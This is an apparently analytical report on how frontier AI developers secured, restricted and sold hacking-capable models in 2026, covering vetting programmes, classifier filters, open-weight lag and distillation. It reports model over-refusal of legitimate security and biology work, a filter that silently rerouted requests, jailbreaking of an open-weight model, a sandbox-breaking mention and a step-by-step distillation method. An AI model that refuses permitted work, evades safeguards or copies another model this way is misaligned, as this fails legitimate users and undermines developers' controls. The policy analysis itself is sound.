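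These sources were anonymous, but the Hacktron break-in supports what they said about the code, since one employee's account was enough to read it. OpenAI has begun to respond. In August 2026 an executive moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work, according to one of NDTV's sources. A former member of OpenAI's safety team told Vox that security had improved, but that time pressure still made it hard for the company to be careful enough.

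Earlier outside assessments also found poor security. In June 2024 Gladstone AI, a company that advises US agencies, met insiders from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other developers. The Washington Times (2024) described the security Gladstone found at some of them as "pitiful". Consistent with this, Belfield judged the same year that no company met SL3. Developers may have improved a good deal since then, but outsiders cannot determine what level they have achieved from their replies to the 2026 incidents, which mostly describe how much they spend and what the intruders failed to reach.

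Hacktron's researchers stopped on purpose, and there is no sign that Cathedral tried to take the weights, so Infobae goes too far in arguing that the security around the models held in the 2026 incidents. A better sign for Anthropic is that Cathedral tried for several days to break into Anthropic's software directly and failed before turning to the company's suppliers.

Developers can probably keep their weights from amateurs and from criminals who attack whichever company is easiest. They have not shown that they can keep their methods and internal discussions from a small, skilled team with a few thousand dollars' worth of AI, or from one of their own engineers. An intelligence agency could recruit such an engineer, use software flaws that nobody else knows about, and continue its intrusion after finding something sensitive. No developer has publicly shown that it could protect its weights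 from such an agency.

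## How do developers limit dangerous uses and still sell their models?

Even if a developer's weights were perfectly secure, it would still have to decide what customers may do with the model. Defenders and attackers can send identical requests, so developers also look at who is asking. By late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both sold their best models in two versions, a public one with filters on the riskiest subjects and a less filtered one for customers they had vetted.

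### Project Glasswing

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general sale on 7 April 2026 because it judged that the model could outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Besides the flaw in OpenBSD, the model had found a 16-year-old one in FFmpeg, a video tool built into many other programs. Automated tests had run the faulty line of code five million times without catching the flaw. The model had also combined several flaws in the core of Linux, the operating system on most servers, so that someone with an ordinary account could take complete control of a machine.

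Anthropic did not have filters good enough to stop customers misusing the model, and it planned to test new ones on a less dangerous model first. But it expected other developers to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The people who maintain important software needed to find its flaws before rivals released those models, so Anthropic gave them early access to its own through a programme called Project Glasswing.

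A partner gets the model through Anthropic's service or a cloud provider, uses it to look for flaws in the partner's software, checks the reported flaws and repairs the real ones. Partners share what they learn where they can. Anthropic's policy is to keep a flaw private for 90 days after its discovery or, if it is repaired sooner, for about 45 days after the repair, so users have time to update. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits to cover the early costs and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

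Anthropic chose the partners itself. The 11 organisations that joined at the launch included Apple, Microsoft, Google, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and over 40 others that build or maintain critical software also got access. On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 more, in over 15 countries, bringing the total to about 200. Many of the newcomers worked in power, water, healthcare or communications. They also included NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, according to a Financial Times report cited by Techzine. Anthropic said an attack on any of the partners' code could do serious damage, and it estimated that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

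Anthropic reported that by 22 May the partners had together found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, the two most serious grades. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical, and thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an earlier Claude model.

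All these figures come from Anthropic and its partners. Outsiders can't check most of them, because publishing a list of unfixed flaws would help attackers. Mozilla's figure is the easiest to believe, since it counts fixes in a public release of an open-source program, although part of the increase may come from Mozilla searching harder for flaws.

Anthropic also ran the model on more than 1,000 open-source projects, where it flagged 6,202 possible flaws that it rated in the two most serious grades. Reviewers, mostly from six independent security firms, examined 1,752 of these. They found that 1,587 were real but only 1,094 were as serious as the model had rated them, so more than a third of the warnings they checked were false or overstated. Anthropic projected that nearly 3,900 of the 6,202 would prove serious, which assumes that the reviewed warnings were typical of the rest.

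Maintainers had fixed only 75 of the estimated 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. Many of the reports were recent, and Anthropic says it probably does not count some repairs. But volunteers maintain much of this software, and some had asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write repairs. Early access helps defenders only if they can finish the repairs before attackers get a similar model.

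### One model in two versions

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of its restricted model, Mythos 5, with filters that Mythos 5 lacks. A classifier, a program that sorts requests, looks for high-risk work in cybersecurity or biology. If it finds none, Fable answers with its full ability. If it finds some, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). Anthropic offered Mythos 5 to the organisations that already had Mythos Preview. A US government order took both models offline three days after the release, but Anthropic kept the two-version design for their successors.

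The filters have little effect on most customers, so Anthropic can sell the public nearly everything its model can do. Its *Claude Mythos 5.2* confirms that the public Fable 5.2 and the restricted Mythos 5.2, released in November, are the same underlying model. On one test of scientific work, Fable scored 74.6 per cent and Mythos 75.3 per cent, a gap that Anthropic attributes to Fable's safeguards. Anthropic has also cut the price of the restricted version, from $125 per million output tokens for Mythos Preview to $40 for Mythos 5.2.

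OpenAI trains separate models for some of its vetted users. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes three levels of access and illustrates them with a request for a program that exploits a published flaw, which a defender might need to check that a repair works. Standard GPT-5.5 refuses or offers a harmless substitute. For a vetted customer, the same model writes the program but declines to use it on a live system. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI gave to a smaller group, will also use the program on a live system. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less and did not expect it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5.

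In August OpenAI introduced two tiers in Daybreak, its programme for cyber defenders. Daybreak Blue removes the filters around OpenAI's general models, such as GPT-5.6 Sol. Daybreak Red offers models trained for security work, including the new GPT-5.6-Cyber. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports an internal test of how often the models carried out advanced requests, such as getting round a login:

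| Model | Access | Requests completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Removing the filters made almost no difference to these requests, because GPT-5.6 Sol itself refuses them. OpenAI had to train a different model to serve penetration testers, whom companies hire to attack their own systems.

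In one of OpenAI's published examples, GPT-5.6-Cyber complied with a request for a tool that gets past the password store on a Mac and decrypts the browser's cookies, the small files that can keep a user logged in. The request did not specify whose Mac it was, so the main protection was that OpenAI had vetted the customer.

### What the filters cost legitimate users

A filter that rarely makes mistakes can still block mostly legitimate work if attackers send only a small share of the requests. Suppose that attackers send 100 of every 100,000 security requests, and that the filter blocks 95 per cent of these but also 2 per cent of the legitimate ones. It would then block 95 malicious requests and 1,998 legitimate ones, so about 95 per cent of its blocks would be mistakes. Loosening the filter would block fewer legitimate requests but let more malicious ones through.

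Anthropic's head of product management for research told Axios in June that the company was being deliberately conservative with Fable 5 and would refuse some legitimate security work. Two months later, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders were facing high refusal rates across frontier models.

Anthropic has since loosened its filters. According to SecurityWeek, it expected the filters on Opus 5, a later public model, to trigger about 85 per cent less often than those on Fable 5. Customers could use Opus 5 to search source code for flaws, but not for penetration testing or writing exploits. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 had about 55 per cent fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 in early testing. Anthropic says that the new safeguards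 are just as robust. If that is true, and customers were sending similar requests, about half or more of the earlier blocks were unnecessary.

All these figures come from Anthropic, and they are relative, so customers can't use them to work out how often to expect a block. The 60 per cent fall that Anthropic reported for cybersecurity could mean a drop from 10 blocked requests in 100 to 4, or from 10 in 10,000 to 4. How much the blocks affect customers also depends heavily on their work. Most people will rarely ask for anything risky, but Fable 5.2 still blocks most biology research tasks and passes them to Opus 5. An answer from Opus 5 is better than none, but a biologist who pays for the strongest model gets a weaker one for much of their work.

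### Vetting customers and monitoring their use

Customers whose work is blocked can ask the developer to vet them. Anthropic's earlier scheme, described in *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, had a single level of access. It allowed vetted customers to do work that defenders also do, such as exploiting flaws, but never work that is almost always malicious, such as writing ransomware. In October 2026 Anthropic replaced this with three tiers, set out in its *Cyber Verification Program*, and moved the Glasswing partners into the highest.

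| Tier | Work it allows | Who may apply | Approved users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to break-ins, analysing malicious software, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit |
| Red Team Access | Authorised mock attacks, writing exploits | Organisations | Up to 75 |
| Specialized Access | Authorised mock attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 |

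An individual applicant shows a passport or other official photo ID and may have to take a selfie. An organisation gives its business registration number and describes its security work. For Red Team Access, it must also provide evidence of its expertise, such as a professional accreditation, and confirm that it runs background checks on its staff. Anthropic aims to decide within two days for Defense Access and two weeks for Red Team Access, and it reviews applications for Specialized Access together with the US government. Approval covers work on the customer's own systems, so a security company that wants to use the model for its clients has to apply again.

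In *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, the security practitioner Helton compares this vetting to the identity checks banks run on new customers. US law makes banks liable if they ignore criminal use of their accounts, whereas AI developers set up these programmes themselves.

Developers also monitor customers after approving them. By default, Anthropic keeps requests to Mythos models and the answers for 30 days so it can look for misuse. From September, OpenAI required individual Daybreak users to have hardware security keys, which make their accounts much harder to hijack with a stolen password. These measures reduce the risk but can't remove it, as the reported unauthorised use of Mythos Preview suggests.

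A developer can also sell a finished service instead of open access to the model. Since August, Anthropic has let business customers run Mythos 5 inside Claude Security, a product that scans their code and suggests repairs, according to *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. These customers don't need to join the verification programme. OpenAI similarly puts its cyber models into security companies' products, according to *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026). Selling finished services reaches far more defenders than vetting each one would, but they can only do what the product was built for.

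### Holding a model back

A developer that keeps a model to itself prevents customers from misusing it but earns nothing from selling it. Developers have mostly done this for short periods while they prepared safeguards. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it was delaying GPT-6 Astra because of the hacking abilities the model had shown in tests, and it released the model on 3 September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as the company's first model to reach "Critical", a level of cyber capability in its risk rules. With the right tools, a model at this level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems, and ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

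OpenAI strengthened its protections before releasing Astra, which refuses some cyber requests. Two months later, the company gave a limited number of Daybreak Red customers access to GPT-6 Cyber, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*. OpenAI says GPT-6 Cyber beats Astra on most cyber tasks, even when Astra does not refuse. Google also restricted access to Gemini 4 Argon at launch.

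OpenAI and Anthropic have become more alike in how they give cyber defenders access to their models. In May, Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026) contrasted Anthropic, which had given about 40 organisations access to Mythos Preview, with OpenAI, which let companies apply for a model with fewer safeguards. By November, OpenAI reported having thousands of security professionals in Daybreak, and Anthropic was accepting applications, including from individuals.

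### Should developers choose who gets access?

Developers have good arguments for making these decisions themselves. They have trained and tested the model, they can see how people use it, and they can change a filter or close an account at once. Anthropic expanded Glasswing from about 50 partners to about 200 in eight weeks. If rivals catch up within 6 to 12 months, a government that spent a year writing rules for choosing partners would use up the whole head start.

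Critics object that private companies are deciding who may use the best tools for defending everyone's computers. Axios called Anthropic and OpenAI "kingmakers" and reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. The Next Web's *OpenAI paused a model over cyber risk on Friday* points out that OpenAI's risk rules govern how capable a model is and not who may use it, so they don't settle the matter.

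The complaint that developers publish no criteria was more justified in the spring than it is now. Anthropic had explained in general terms why its Glasswing partners mattered, but an organisation that wanted to join could not look up what it had to prove. The October rules list the documents each kind of applicant needs. They also state that meeting the listed conditions for Red Team Access does not guarantee approval.

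Applicants still have little recourse if Anthropic turns them down. The earlier scheme had an appeal form, and Anthropic admitted that it expected to reject some eligible applicants by mistake. Under the October rules, a rejected applicant can reapply after seven days. Anthropic can also withdraw access at its "sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. In each case the company reviews its own decision, so a security firm that loses access to Anthropic's best model cannot appeal to anyone independent within the programme.

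Developers also have a commercial interest in which partners they choose. Amazon, Google and Microsoft were among the first Glasswing partners, and all three sell access to Anthropic's models through their cloud services. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, also among the first partners, sell security products and compete with firms that were not included. This does not show that Anthropic chose these five companies for business reasons. Their software protects or runs a large share of the world's computers, so a neutral body would probably have picked most of them too. But outsiders can't tell how much business considerations affected the less obvious choices.

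A developer's interest in selling its model also affects when it decides that its filters are good enough. On 2 June Anthropic wrote that it had not yet built the safeguards needed to release a model like Mythos Preview to everyone, and that it knew of no other developer that had. A week later it put Fable 5 on general sale. The safeguards may have been nearly finished by 2 June, and Anthropic did set them strictly, but it stood to gain from the release and also judged whether they were ready.

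Letting officials choose who gets access would not necessarily be fairer. When the US government approved more than 100 organisations for Mythos 5 in June, a lawyer at a free-speech group complained that nobody knew how they had been picked, according to The News International's *US approves Anthropic's Mythos AI for over 100 organizations*. In April, Anthropic suggested that an independent body might eventually run projects like Glasswing. Such a body could also hear appeals from rejected applicants after the developer had decided, so the developer could still act within days.

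## How long does restriction keep a capability scarce?

Anthropic and OpenAI can choose who uses their own models, but they can't stop other developers from reaching the same capabilities and giving them to everyone. The lead time from a restriction is the interval between a capability's first appearance and its availability to anyone who wants it. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models, calls this preparation time, because defenders with access to the best closed models can use it to repair their systems. Most estimates of this interval from 2026 are between four and seven months.

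The end of this interval is harder to date than the start, because publishing a model's weights doesn't immediately let everyone run it. The August model from the Chinese developer Z.ai has 753 billion parameters, according to its public download page, *GLM-5.3* (2026). At one byte each, they would fill about 750 gigabytes of memory, far more than a home computer has. An engineer who writes as jyn estimated in September that a smaller version, GLM-5.3 Flash, would run on hardware costing $5,000 to $15,000. People without the hardware may be able to rent access. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe expects a black market in hosted open-weight models. Most researchers end the interval when the developer publishes the weights, which is sensible because nobody can reverse publication.

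### Measuring the lag

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones. It compared them using its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch took the highest-scoring open-weight model and looked for the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better.

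The scores are uncertain, so the researchers recalculated them many times from random samples of the test results. They counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it beat the closed model in at least 5 per cent of these recalculations. When they instead required its actual score to be higher than the closed model's, the average lag rose to six months.

Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released on 20 April, scored 151.6. GPT-5 had scored 150.0 the previous August, and Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 on 18 November, so K2.6 was at least five months behind by the strict count. But its score could be wrong by several points, so by the lenient count it may be level with Gemini 3 Pro, which would shorten the lag.

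In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier in hacking ability. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June, did about as well on 70 short tasks as the best models from February. AISI also tested it on a simulated company network, where a full attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which is nearly seven months older. AISI gives the network result less weight because it has fewer tests of this kind and can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan. CAISI also judged GLM-5.2 similar at cyber tasks to Claude Opus 4.6, a February model.

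Two other estimates are slightly longer. Epoch AI's list of findings, *Open-weight models*, puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on an index of cyber tests in October. According to the podcast 80,000 Hours, Chinese models are six and a half months behind American ones across dozens of tests. The two comparisons are nearly the same, since most Chinese developers publish their weights and the leading open-weight models in these studies are Chinese.

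| Source | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May | Open-weight and closed models, general ability | 4 months (6 by the strict count) |
| AISI, July | Open-weight and closed models, hacking | 4 months on short tasks, nearly 7 on a simulated network |
| Epoch AI, October | Open-weight and closed models, hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| 80,000 Hours | Chinese and American models, dozens of tests | 6.5 months |

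These estimates are more consistent than they seem. Switching between Epoch's two definitions of catching up changes the result from four months to six. The remaining differences may come from the choice of tests and from timing. Developers release models at intervals, so the lag shrinks on the day a good open-weight model appears and grows until the next one.

The trends are harder to reconcile. By AISI's tests, open-weight models were catching up, because the lag had shrunk from the 6 to 10 months measured through most of 2025. But Epoch's average lag for general ability rose from three months to four.

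Epoch gives two reasons why its figure may be too low. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, plausibly because their developers train harder for the public ones. Epoch also includes only models with enough public scores, so its frontier may omit closed models that developers have held back, and lead time matters most for those models. Still, open-weight models have made real progress outside the benchmarks. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judge that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, Moonshot's July model, can do much of the programming work that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast.

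All these measurements show how old a closed model is when an open-weight model matches it, but not how long the newest closed model will stay ahead. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that GLM-5.2 scored 51 on another general index in June, matching a closed model only 3.4 months older. The best closed model at the time scored 60, and the 3.4-month lag did not show how long it would take to close that nine-point gap. After a large jump at the frontier, catching up can take much longer than the last measured lag.

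### Did open-weight models catch Mythos Preview?

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. If open-weight models trail by four to seven months, equivalents should have appeared between 7 August and 7 November. AISI had warned against relying on such a forecast. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* found that the model was a step up from its predecessors. AISI said its July measurement could not predict whether open-weight models would repeat a jump of that size.

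A closed rival arrived much sooner. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, 16 days after Anthropic's announcement. According to The Decoder, GPT-5.5 succeeded 71.4 per cent of the time on AISI's hardest short tasks and Mythos Preview 68.6 per cent, a difference within the margin of error. The public version of GPT-5.5 had filters, so its release didn't end the lead time, which from then on depended on OpenAI's safeguards as well as Anthropic's choice of partners.

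A hacker has to find a flaw and then build an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to cause harm. Epoch AI treats these as separate skills and found that Mythos Preview was a major advance in building exploits.

Open-weight models caught up on time, or early, at finding flaws. The security company Semgrep tested GLM-5.2 in June, just over two months after the announcement. Sivesind (2026) reported in *Alert* that GLM-5.2 was in roughly the same range as Anthropic's model on certain detection tasks. In August GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 per cent on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that Mythos Preview had scored 83.1 per cent in April. But CyberGym had almost stopped distinguishing between strong models, as all eight in Z.ai's comparison, from GLM-5.2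 to GPT-5.6 Sol, scored between 77 and 85 per cent.

Open-weight models were slower to catch up at building exploits. Semgrep's co-founder told SC Media in July that Mythos Preview's real strength was turning a suspected flaw into a working exploit, and that open-weight models had not matched it there. The same month, British and American officials tested Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, a set of 41 flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the best American models managed to run code of their own choosing on the target, the most serious outcome, for about 20 of the 41 flaws, while Kimi K3 never did. Kimi K3 did, however, complete the 32-step attack on the simulated company network in one of ten attempts.

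GLM-5.3 narrowed the gap a month later, scoring 54.4 per cent on ExploitBench, compared with 32 per cent for Kimi K3 and 78 per cent for Mythos 5. On another test, ExploitGym, it completed 130 tasks in six hours each, compared with 247 for Mythos 5, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Z.ai produced the GLM-5.3 scores itself, but its ExploitBench results for Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 match those of the British and American officials, which makes its other results easier to believe.

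Mythos 5 came out two months after Mythos Preview, so these scores don't show directly how close GLM-5.3 came to the earlier model. Epoch's October estimate of a six-to-seven-month lag is more useful. It puts GLM-5.3, released in August, level with the frontier in January or February, before Mythos Preview existed. GLM-5.3 was the strongest open-weight model on Epoch's cyber index, so by that measure no open-weight model had matched Mythos Preview six months after its announcement. The next releases were less likely to match it, because several Chinese developers had begun to reduce their models' hacking abilities.

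But an attacker only needs a model that is good enough for a particular attack. In October Epoch tested GLM-5.3 on security fixes that were public in Firefox's code but had not yet reached users. The model turned them into working exploits for six Firefox releases, at about $1,000 each, that needed one click from the victim. Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* reports that Mythos Preview had built 8 working exploits from 18 Firefox fixes. The tests differ too much to rank the two models, but they show that GLM-5.3 can do some of the same dangerous work. Anyone could download it by the end of August, less than five months after Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview.

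### How distillation shortens the lead

The United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China. On computing power alone, researchers would expect Chinese models to be about 13 months behind, according to 80,000 Hours, which is twice the lag it reports. The podcast attributes the difference to distillation, which a developer can carry out in five steps:

1. The developer prepares a large set of requests that cover the abilities it wants, such as programming problems.
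2. It sends them to the stronger model and records the answers, along with any reasoning the service shows.
3. It throws out the bad answers. With programming problems it can do this automatically, by running the code.
4. It fine-tunes its own model on the rest. For each token of a recorded answer, the training algorithm adjusts the weights so that the model gives that token a higher probability, given the request and the tokens before it.
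5. It tests the result and prepares new requests on whatever the model still gets wrong.

A paying customer can do all of this, since the answers it buys are also the training data. The terms of service can forbid it, but the requests often resemble ordinary work. 80,000 Hours reports Anthropic's claim that Alibaba exchanged more than 151 million messages with Claude in three months, or about 1.7 million a day. If Alibaba had spread them over 10,000 accounts (an invented figure), each would have sent about 170 a day, which a busy programmer's automated tools might also send. The total doesn't show how many of the answers Alibaba used for training. In September, three US agencies also accused six Chinese firms of distilling Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

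80,000 Hours reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that distillation closes about half the gap between Chinese and American models. The site compares this effect to having four times as many chips. These figures are consistent if each fourfold increase in computing power saves the same amount of time. A sixteenfold advantage is two fourfold increases, so if it is worth 13 months, each increase is worth six and a half.

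However, factors other than distillation may explain why the gap is smaller than computing power predicts. Chinese developers have also found ways to get more out of their chips, and more than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degree in China. Z.ai says that GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that all its gains came from post-training. According to KrASIA, the company credits reinforcement learning, with the model practising longer and more varied programming tasks and learning from the results. A model trained this way can surpass any model it once copied. But Z.ai has little reason to disclose copying, and reinforcement learning works better for a model that has already learned a lot from a stronger one. The public evidence doesn't separate the effects of distillation and reinforcement learning well enough to confirm the estimate of half.

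Distillation may also help explain why open-weight models caught up faster at finding flaws than at exploiting them. The Decoder says it may explain Kimi K3's weak results on exploits. A developer copying a model this way can record only the answers it receives, and American developers' filters block many requests for exploits. If so, restricting a model's riskiest functions also makes them harder to copy, while its general programming skill continues to spread. GLM-5.3's improvement within a month of Kimi K3 suggests that practice can partly replace the answers that filters block.

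### China begins to restrict its own models

Chinese developers publish most of the leading open-weight models, so restricted capabilities would stay scarce for longer if they stopped. Ding and Anderson report that in October 2026 China's Ministry of Commerce proposed an export ban on AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure or government networks, or threaten military targets. The draft could also limit the use of "world-leading" language models abroad.

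Before the ban took effect, Tencent reduced the abilities of Hy4, Moonshot did the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Alibaba withheld the weights of its new flagship. Z.ai had done much less in August. It delayed the weights of GLM-5.3 by about two weeks for security checks, limited the most sensitive functions to selected users in the meantime, and then published the model. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary limit with the lasting registration rules at OpenAI and Anthropic. Z.ai also used its model for defence, and listed 2,436 flaws it had identified in 269 open-source projects.

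The Chinese restrictions may not last. An analyst at TeamT5, which tracks hacking in the region, told Ding and Anderson that the Chinese government increasingly sees these abilities as strategic assets. If so, it may care more about who has them than about preventing their use. Alibaba may also have withheld its weights to make money. According to 80,000 Hours, China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, and it is hard to charge for a model that anyone can download. If security was only part of the reason, a change in policy or in the market could lead companies to release weights again.

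An export ban also can't remove models that are already public. Z.ai's page for GLM-5.3 showed about 410,000 downloads in a month, though one user may have made many of them. The founder of the Chinese safety company Fangcun AI told Ding and Anderson that removing material on cyberattacks from the training data makes misuse harder, but that no method eliminates the risk.

Criminals were using open-weight models well before the export proposal. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported in June that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easy it was to jailbreak GLM-5.2. In October the security company CrowdStrike said that hackers had used DeepSeek's model to attack organisations in 14 countries. In AISI's hacking tests, DeepSeek's V4-Pro got less far through the simulated network than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was itself behind the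 frontier when it came out seven months earlier. But AISI estimated that a full V4-Pro run cost $1.19, compared with about $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. The attacks might have succeeded without AI, but CrowdStrike's finding suggests that restricting the strongest models leaves criminals with cheaper ones that they find useful.

### What a few months are worth

A lead of a few months can bring lasting benefits if defenders use it to fix software, as Mozilla did with Firefox. Once a user installs a fix, that flaw is gone whichever model an attacker has. Even after open-weight models catch up with Mythos Preview, software companies with access to the best closed models can use them to check each new program before attackers get anything as good, as long as those models stay several months ahead.

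But the repairs have to reach users in time. Suppose the lead time is 150 days, and a company needs 30 days to find a flaw, 45 to write and test a repair, and 60 to install it everywhere. It finishes with 15 days to spare. An operator that updates its machines only once a year will probably miss the deadline, no matter how quickly someone else finds and repairs the flaw. In jyn's view, installing repairs is the hard part, because critical systems may need a technician on site or a careful rollout in stages to avoid an outage. A critic of open release similarly argued in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that a hospital can't change its tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can.

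Organisations that are slow to install repairs may even be worse off for a while. A published repair shows attackers where the flaw was, and in Epoch's Firefox test, an open-weight model could turn that information into an exploit. If restricted access helps defenders publish thousands of extra repairs, it also gives attackers clues to flaws that remain on machines without those repairs.

If defenders don't use the time, restriction only postpones attacks. The delay still prevents some harm, since a hospital that would have been attacked in August may be safe until winter, but it then faces the same attackers with the same flaws in its software. Leicht, in *Locked Down*, calls developers' usual assurances "probabilistic and time-limited" and doubts that they will satisfy intelligence officials or worried politicians. Saxe objects that restriction kept Mythos Preview from most defenders while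 attackers were getting near-frontier open-weight models. A defender without access can benefit from the lead time only if its software suppliers have access and it installs their fixes.

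## What does restricted access cost, and who pays?

Even a restriction that works has drawbacks. People who would have used the model for harmless or protective purposes have to wait, the developer loses sales, and customers abroad may discover that another country's government can take a tool away from them. Some of these effects show up in Anthropic's accounts and in court. Others are harder to see, because nobody records the flaws that, for example, a hospital's engineer would have found with a better model.

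### The case for wide diffusion

Much of the world's software never leaves the organisation that uses it. A hospital may have written its own appointment system, and a water company may rely on scripts that only two of its engineers understand. Most of Anthropic's 200 or so Glasswing partners will never see this code, so they can't check it for security flaws. If every organisation had the strongest model, the people who know each system best could check it themselves.

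Having more users also means more varied attempts to find faults. *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026), an essay from the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, argues that a scattered community of developers can spot bugs that one company's staff would miss, though it concedes that a single company may sometimes do better. Hacktron's break-in at OpenAI fits the argument, since a small team exposed a serious weakness once it had a stronger model, although a criminal with the same model might have found that weakness too.

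Restrictions can also spoil outside research on the model. When Fable 5 came out, one of its filters sent requests that looked like distillation to the older Opus 4.8 without any notice to the user. A researcher who triggered the filter would have unknowingly studied Opus 4.8 instead of Fable 5. According to the Stimson Center, AI researchers were dismayed, and Anthropic apologised and made the switch visible two days after the release.

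Developers who sell to everyone have to compete on price. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* cites Morningstar data showing that the price of processing text with AI fell by 97 per cent between the end of 2024 and October 2026. Better chips and methods probably explain much of the fall, but competition probably contributed to OpenAI's fivefold price cut in July and Anthropic's 20 per cent cut to the price of Opus in September. Restricted models, including Mythos, have also become cheaper.

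The economic gains from a model depend on people using it. What customers pay is a rough minimum for what they expect to gain. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports that Anthropic's existing customers were spending about nine times as much in September 2026 as a year earlier. Some were surely experimenting, and companies can misjudge what a tool is worth. But an increase of that size suggests customers kept finding new uses, including many that a developer or official choosing partners in advance would not have predicted.

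The Stimson Center also worries that the few companies and agencies that decide who gets the best models gain power over everyone who depends on them, and that a less scrupulous company could later use the same controls for its own ends. Its essay argues that closed models are often too expensive and too hard to adapt for poorer countries, and that restricting access takes money and attention away from fixing software. It notes that the Trump administration proposed cutting the budget of CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, by $700 million for 2027. But restricting access doesn't have to take resources away from fixing software, since Glasswing limited who could use the model and also put money into fixes.

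### What developers lose

In October 2026 Anthropic published its prospectus, which a company must do before it sells shares to the public. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes for investors how the company makes money and what could stop it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports that Anthropic priced the shares at $83 for a listing on 19 November.

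Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus that releasing more capable models is essential to attracting customers and increasing revenue, The Indian Express reports. According to Yeni Şafak, models less than six months old brought in more than 80 per cent of revenue in the latest quarter. A six-month delay would not necessarily cost Anthropic 80 per cent of its revenue, because many customers who switch to a new model would otherwise have kept paying for the old one.

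A delay costs the developer the extra revenue the new model would have earned. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026) gives Anthropic's third-quarter revenue as $16.96 billion, or about $5.7 billion a month. If a new model would have raised that by 10 per cent (an invented figure), holding it back for a month would cost about $570 million. The loss would be larger if some customers switched to a competitor during that month and stayed there.

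Anthropic is exposed to this because customers can cut their spending at once. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* points out that about 80 per cent of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from customers who pay by use, while many of its computing costs are fixed. By the end of September, Anthropic had committed to spend about $895 billion, nearly all on computing. But customers may find leaving harder than it looks. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), an analysis for investors, argues that a lead on benchmarks fades within about a year but the cost of switching does not, because companies have built Anthropic's programming tool into the way they release software.

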